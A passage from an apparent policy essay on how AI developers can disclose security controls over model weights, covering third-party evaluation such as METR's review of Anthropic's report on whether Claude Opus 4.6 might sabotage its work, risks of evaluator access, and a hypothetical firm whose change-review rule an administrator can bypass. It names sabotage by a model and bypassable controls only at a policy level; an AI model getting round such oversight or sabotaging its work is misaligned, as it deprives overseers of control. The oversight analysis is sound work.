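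Security is a good reason to withhold some facts. An outside attacker would benefit from knowing the names of key holders, the level of traffic that sets off an alarm, or the details of an unfixed bypass. It would help them much less to learn that two people must approve each change and that an independent tester confirmed this in October. Anthropic has already described the steps an employee must take to reach its weights, so it evidently considers some details safe to publish. Revealing that only one person has to approve a change would help an attacker, but a company can fix that before publishing.

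Secrecy is also least useful against insiders. Keeping quiet about the weakness in Fennick's review rule hides it from the charities and some outside attackers, but the platform administrator already knows she can bypass the rule.

A company can show sensitive details to an evaluator who publishes only conclusions. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, assessed the redactions, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Readers have to trust METR as well, but METR doesn't hold Anthropic's administrator keys.

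Giving outside evaluators access creates new targets for attackers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI that Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including stolen credentials and access that outlasts an evaluation. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify giving evaluators only limited, temporary, read-only access, but they are a weak reason to stop evaluators from checking who can change a model, since that mostly requires seeing a list of permissions rather than the weights.

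Fennick could add two facts to the statement it sends its charities: when an outside tester last tried to replace the model without as many people as the rules require, and how many known bypasses remain open. It could withhold the details of each bypass until that bypass is closed.
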